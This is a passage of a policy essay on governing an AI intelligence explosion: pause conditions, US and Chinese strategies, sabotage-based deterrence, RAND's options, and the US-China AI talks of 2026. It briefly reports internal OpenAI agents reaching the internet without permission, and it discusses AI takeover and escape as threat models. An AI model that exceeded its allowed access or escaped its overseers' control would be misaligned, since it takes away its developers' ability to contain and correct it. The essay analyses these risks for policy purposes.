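Anthropic writes that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, who adjudicates and what ends it. Companies have made some progress on the first two. OpenAI's charter used a forecast as its trigger, Anthropic's policy uses an expected doubling, and OpenAI's contract with Microsoft briefly provided for an independent judge. The time between model generations, which Ord wants companies to report, might be a better trigger than either the forecast or the doubling, because outsiders could check it against dated records.

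The conditions for resuming development have received much less attention. OpenAI's framework would halt development until the company had worked out adequate safeguards, but it does not describe them. Conitzer's working group spent two sessions filling a spreadsheet with conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. These ranged from practical steps, such as fixing weaknesses in computer security, to a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI with what is good for humanity. Another condition, which Conitzer thinks was meant seriously, was an assurance that the AI would not take over most of the universe by sending out space probes.

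A developer that accepted the first condition might resume within a year or two, while one that accepted the second might never resume. Companies could therefore agree on when to stop but still be unwilling to stop, because they wouldn't know how long the pause would last. One person assigned to Conitzer's group declined to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list of conditions.

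## How governments plan around the threshold

Governments have choices that AI companies lack. They can restrict exports, inspect data centres, negotiate treaties and even attack a rival's computers. Which of these makes sense depends on whether anyone could see self-improving AI coming, and on what the first country to build it would gain.

### The American race

In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race*, a strategy whose stated goal is global dominance in AI. The White House argued that the country with the largest network of AI companies, suppliers and users will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It planned to remove regulations that slow developers, speed up the construction of data centres and power stations, and persuade allies to buy American AI.

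The White House compared the contest over AI to the space race, but its strategy aims to get ahead and stay ahead, without setting a level of ability, such as AGI, at which the United States would have won. By contrast, President Kennedy set a specific goal in 1961, to land a man on the Moon and bring him home by the end of the decade. After succeeding in 1969, the country could cut the programme back, and it cancelled three later landings.

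The strategy therefore depends less on a finishing line than its title suggests. A country can gradually build up a large industry and loyal customers, and can gradually lose them, as Britain lost its lead in steel. But if the race has no end, the government never reaches a point where it can slow down without risking its lead. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, would have spent six months of a two-year lead on safety.

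President Trump has said that the main thing in the AI race is beating China, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. That goal doesn't specify when the race would end. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes a belief in national security circles that the race is a sprint "toward a clear finish line", which the first country to introduce AGI will cross within the next few years. The paper recommends preparing instead for a marathon in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies.

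In a long race, the country with the best AI can lose if too few of its workers use it. Suppose its AI doubles the output of everyone who works with it, but only a fifth of workers do. Total output rises by 20 percent. A rival whose AI adds only 50 percent, but which is used by three-fifths of workers, gains 30 percent. People who expect a short race could reply that adoption stops mattering once AI can replace the workers, or design weapons without being widely used.

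The US government's main tool for holding China back is restricting its access to chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened restrictions again, including on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the best chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that China's own chip technology was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A shortage of chips this year limits what Chinese developers can do next year and later, so the controls are most useful if the contest is still going on then.

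### Deterrence and the need for a visible line

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also assumes that superintelligence could bring dominance, but it recommends a different policy. Dan Hendrycks of CAIS, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, wrote the paper. They argue that a country rushing toward superintelligence threatens every other country, because it could either lose control of its AI and endanger everyone or keep control and dominate the rest. Its rivals therefore have good reason to stop it, and they already have the means, from hacking that spoils a training run to physical attacks on data centres.

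Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes it as a system in which rivals answer any aggressive bid for sole dominance with preventive sabotage.

Deterrence of this kind works only if the target knows what would trigger the threatened response, and the country making the threat can tell when that has happened and still has time to act. Suppose a developer needs twelve months to get from automated research to an unbeatable lead. A rival that takes six months to be sure of what is going on, and three more to prepare its sabotage, can still stop the developer. If the developer needs only six months, the same rival will be ready three months too late.

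Nobody has agreed on such a line for self-improving AI, and the process is hard to observe. Even METR's team, working inside Anthropic, could estimate the speed-up there only very roughly, and spies would usually know less. Satellites can easily spot new data centres, but a software explosion could happen inside buildings that a rival already monitors. Deterrence is therefore much better suited to an explosion that needs new factories and power stations than to one that needs only better algorithms.

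A government that watches its rivals closely will have false alarms. Suppose the chance that another country makes a real bid for dominance in a given year is 5 percent. Intelligence agencies would notice a real bid 90 percent of the time, but would also raise the alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. About two-thirds of their alarms would be false, and each false alarm would put pressure on the government to attack a project that was no threat.

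Hendrycks and his co-authors expect espionage to come before sabotage, so a government would learn a lot about a project before acting. They also suggest inspections, in which AI could help protect commercial secrets. The recent intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic support their view, but Christiano wants the companies to prevent such intrusions. If they did, hacking might no longer work, and a country would have to threaten data centres with missiles instead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls that situation "dangerously unstable".

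Other critics also worry about escalation. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that they are describing a standoff that may soon exist, not calling for attacks. They think the shared vulnerability of AI projects can prevent conflict, as the fear of nuclear retaliation did, if governments manage it carefully.

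The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than "Superintelligence Strategy" suggests. A government that threatens nuclear retaliation has to carry out the threat only after an unmistakable attack. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), it would have to strike first, at a project that had not yet harmed anyone, based on a forecast of what the project would become. Governments are more likely to misjudge that kind of forecast than to misjudge whether a nuclear attack has happened.

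Even if deterrence works, it would probably only delay advanced AI. *Against racing to AGI* finds it implausible that sabotage would halt AI permanently, though it might hold back the most advanced systems for a while. The threat of sabotage would also reduce the incentive to race, since each country would expect its rivals to slow it down.

### Keeping options open

A government may not know which account of the threshold is right. RAND's 2026 strategy for the United States, called Freedom of Action, starts from that uncertainty. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, explains that it aims both to secure American advantage and to ensure that humanity survives "with agency" through the arrival of superintelligence. It has four parts:

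- **AI and society.** The government would invest in AI safety and in tools that preserve human agency, share the benefits of AI, and prepare people for disruption.
- **Security.** It would learn to assess advanced AI at home and abroad, keep track of computing power, and develop the technology to verify future agreements.
- **National security institutions.** It would overhaul them so that they can use AI and cope with the changes it brings.
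- **Capacity to respond.** It would inform decision-makers, help citizens and firms to use AI well, and write emergency plans.

RAND also describes seven more committed strategies. They include American dominance, developing safe superintelligence jointly with China, and a verified global moratorium. Under another, the United States would stop its own most advanced work and, if necessary, destroy foreign projects. The bleakest is to build scattered, self-sustaining settlements where some people could survive after everything else had failed. The choice depends on five questions:

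| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI close to being so dangerous that its benefits aren't worth the risk? | Buy time and build defences | The case for speeding up is stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI live together stably? | Build and use advanced AI | Restrain or suppress it |
| Can countries cooperate to hold back? | Cooperate | Restraint requires coercion |
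| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | Acting alone may be sensible, if the country can keep its lead | Nobody can dictate terms to the world |
| Can a government suppress AI projects at home or abroad? | Deterrence is possible | Some developers can press on while others hold back |

A government can do useful work before it has answered any of the questions about the threshold. Being able to track computing power, for example, would help whether the government wanted a moratorium, wanted to deter a rival, or only wanted to know how far ahead it was.

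No country can keep every option open indefinitely. Rapid development makes a moratorium harder by spreading the knowledge it would have to contain, while a country that holds back loses some of the lead it would need for dominance. The chance of an agreement to share the benefits, which MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend, also disappears once one country has won. A government that follows Freedom of Action still has to decide when to give up some of its options, and an intelligence explosion could leave it very little time to do so.

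Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, thinks that in practice the United States is mostly following another of RAND's seven strategies, acceleration, which relies on markets and competition to produce safety along the way. He compares this to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), propose making AI systems and the industry around them more resilient, and preparing to counter rapid changes in an adversary's military AI capabilities. They would neither try to win the race nor restrict its pace, and they see the belief in a lasting first-mover advantage as itself dangerous. Their strategy is a sensible way to spend money if leads are temporary, but it would help much less against a rival whose advantage was decisive.

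### Slowing the explosion down

In September 2026, more than 20 researchers asked governments to prepare ways to control an intelligence explosion. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises their paper, whose first author is Alan Chan. His co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026), they wrote in a personal capacity, which matters in Pachocki's case because OpenAI hopes to build a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028.

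Chan and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that AI systems did 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent five months earlier. They also mention tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that they also list things that could prevent an explosion, including shortages of computing power, diminishing returns and training time.

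They first ask for information, through auditors inside the leading companies and regular reports on how much research AI does, how fast it is progressing, how companies divide their research spending, and whether AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. Outsiders lack several of these figures, which they need to calculate whether the acceleration can sustain itself. Governments could also ask for generation times, as Ord suggests.

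They also propose a speed limit on the growth of AI's abilities. A speed limit applies to a rate, so nobody has to locate a threshold, and it would be useful even if progress were perfectly smooth. But the speed is hard to measure. If the law allowed twice the old pace, METR's central estimate for Anthropic would be just below the limit, but the margin of error would extend well above it, so a regulator could neither clear the company nor prove that it had broken the law. A minimum time between model generations would be cruder but much easier to enforce, though companies might respond by making each generation a bigger step.

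Other proposals would apply inside the companies. Regulators could set safety requirements that a developer must meet before it continues, require it to do automated research on networks cut off from the internet, and monitor the riskiest experiments closely enough to shut them down. Isolating the networks would make it harder for people to steal models and for an AI to escape.

One country's rules would not bind developers elsewhere, so Chan and colleagues also want international agreements under which countries could slow progress "without fear of falling behind". They propose developing the tools to verify these agreements before an explosion begins. This makes sense because a six-month explosion could end before inspectors agreed on what to measure. Chan and colleagues also ask governments to clarify how deterrence would apply during an explosion, so that nobody escalates unexpectedly.

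Chan and colleagues accept one of the racers' main premises. They think an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, and that even the prospect of this could provoke a conflict. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, build a whole argument on that point. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, a race is extremely dangerous, for three reasons:

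- **War between great powers.** A country that expects to be at its rival's mercy within a year has a strong reason to attack while it still can.
- **Loss of control.** Developers in a hurry have less time to make sure that the AI obeys them, and the more powerful it is, the worse a failure would be.
- **The end of liberal democracy.** Whoever controlled a system able to overpower every foreign army could probably overpower domestic opponents too.

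They conclude that governments face a trust dilemma over superintelligence rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would rather hold back, but only if the other does too, as in Grace's game when the chance of disaster is about 50%.

To illustrate how much trust this takes with invented numbers, suppose a government values joint restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, both countries racing at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. It should then hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. If inspections would expose cheating early, and so raise the value of the worst outcome from 0 to 1, the rival need only seem 50% likely to hold back. But if racing alone were worth 5, the government should race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

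The main question is therefore whether a country that raced alone would end up better off than under joint restraint. Katzke and Futerman think it would not, because of the three dangers. Aschenbrenner shares their premise about military power but dismissed a treaty because he expected countries to gain by cheating. A country would gain only if it kept control of its AI and its rivals did not attack first. If Christiano is right that the chance of an AI takeover is close to 50% when development goes at full speed, the gain from cheating is much smaller than Aschenbrenner assumed. This argument doesn't apply to a government that expects any lead to be temporary, but such a government has less reason to race.

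*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would add to existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war. Taiwan also makes most of the world's advanced chips, so both countries' AI plans depend on the island.

The AI Futures Project would go much further than a speed limit. In *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Countries also deliberately leave their computing power vulnerable to attack by one another, which the group calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Making the research public would remove the lasting advantage of reaching superintelligence first, and data centres are much more visible targets than algorithms. But a country that secretly broke the agreement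 could start from the best methods in the world.

### What China says it is aiming for

Whether any of these strategies would work depends partly on what China wants. None of its government's best-known published goals for AI is to reach superintelligence first. A 2017 plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 concentrates on use. It calls for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, and for an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. Another country could meet the same targets without stopping China from meeting them, so the policy is much closer to RAND's marathon than to a sprint.

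President Xi Jinping mostly talks about control when he discusses advanced AI. When he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said China and the United States should guard against AI's safety risks and make sure people always control it, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

These statements are only moderate evidence about what China would do, because a country that is behind has reason to ask the leader for restraint. Chinese companies also have aims of their own, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive described superintelligence as the company's ultimate goal. Bessent says that Chinese buyers have ordered few H200 chips because the country is trying to build its own. Making its own chips would suit a government preparing for a long contest, but also one that meant to race later without depending on American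 suppliers.

If American officials wrongly believe that China is sprinting, they accept the dangers of an avoidable race and may convince China to start one. If they wrongly believe that it isn't, a sudden Chinese effort could catch them unprepared. Better information about large Chinese training projects would reduce both risks.

### The talks of September and November 2026

During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both leaders had agreed to use that term for the technology, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*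 (2026) calls them the "AI Dialogue" and lists them seventh.

The difference in wording matters for anyone who wants to regulate a threshold, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. If officials use it for existing systems, they need another word for AI that far exceeds the best humans, and a promise about "superintelligence" could mean almost anything. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders returned to the subject in November without discussing a definition.

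The White House didn't explain what would count as an incident either. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Even a vaguely defined channel could be useful, because a government whose AI accidentally broke into a foreign network could say so before the other side mistook it for an attack. Such accidents already happen within one country. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents reached the internet without permission.

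American officials also set limits on the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

Bessent gave a more cooperative account on 10 November, a week before he left for Shenzhen. He expected the two countries to share good ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he similarly warned that regulation could hamper innovation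 (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The disputes over chips and export controls also remained (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

In an interview the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions and that people should always be involved. He considered this one of the meeting's major achievements. Xinhua's account includes Xi's general remark about human control but not this agreement. "Involved" is also a weak requirement, since an officer with ten seconds to approve an AI's recommendation is involved in the decision. In the same interview, Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

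The agreement that Bessent described concerns AI used in combat and does not address AI that builds better AI, which would be the source of an intelligence explosion. Neither government has announced any limit on automated research or any right to inspect the other's developers. The measures so far still allow a race, but they give officials on both sides the regular contact they would need to negotiate anything stronger. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

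### What each strategy takes for granted

A government that chooses one of these strategies is also betting on how the threshold works.

| Assumption about the threshold | Policy it favours | Cost of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The first country to cross gains lasting dominance and keeps control of its AI | Race, and protect the lead | The country risks war or loss of control for an advantage that rivals soon match |
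| Rivals can see a country approaching in time to stop it | Deter it by threatening sabotage | A false alarm starts a conflict, or a real attempt goes unnoticed |
| There is no decisive line, and the gains come from wide use | Spread AI through the economy and build resilience | A rival gains a decisive lead, or an AI escapes control, while the government is promoting adoption |
| Nobody can yet tell which of these is true | Pay to keep options open | The government decides too late, after the best options have gone |
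| Crossing in a hurry endangers everyone, and countries can check on one another | Slow down under a verified agreement | Medical and economic benefits arrive later, and a country that cheats may take the lead |
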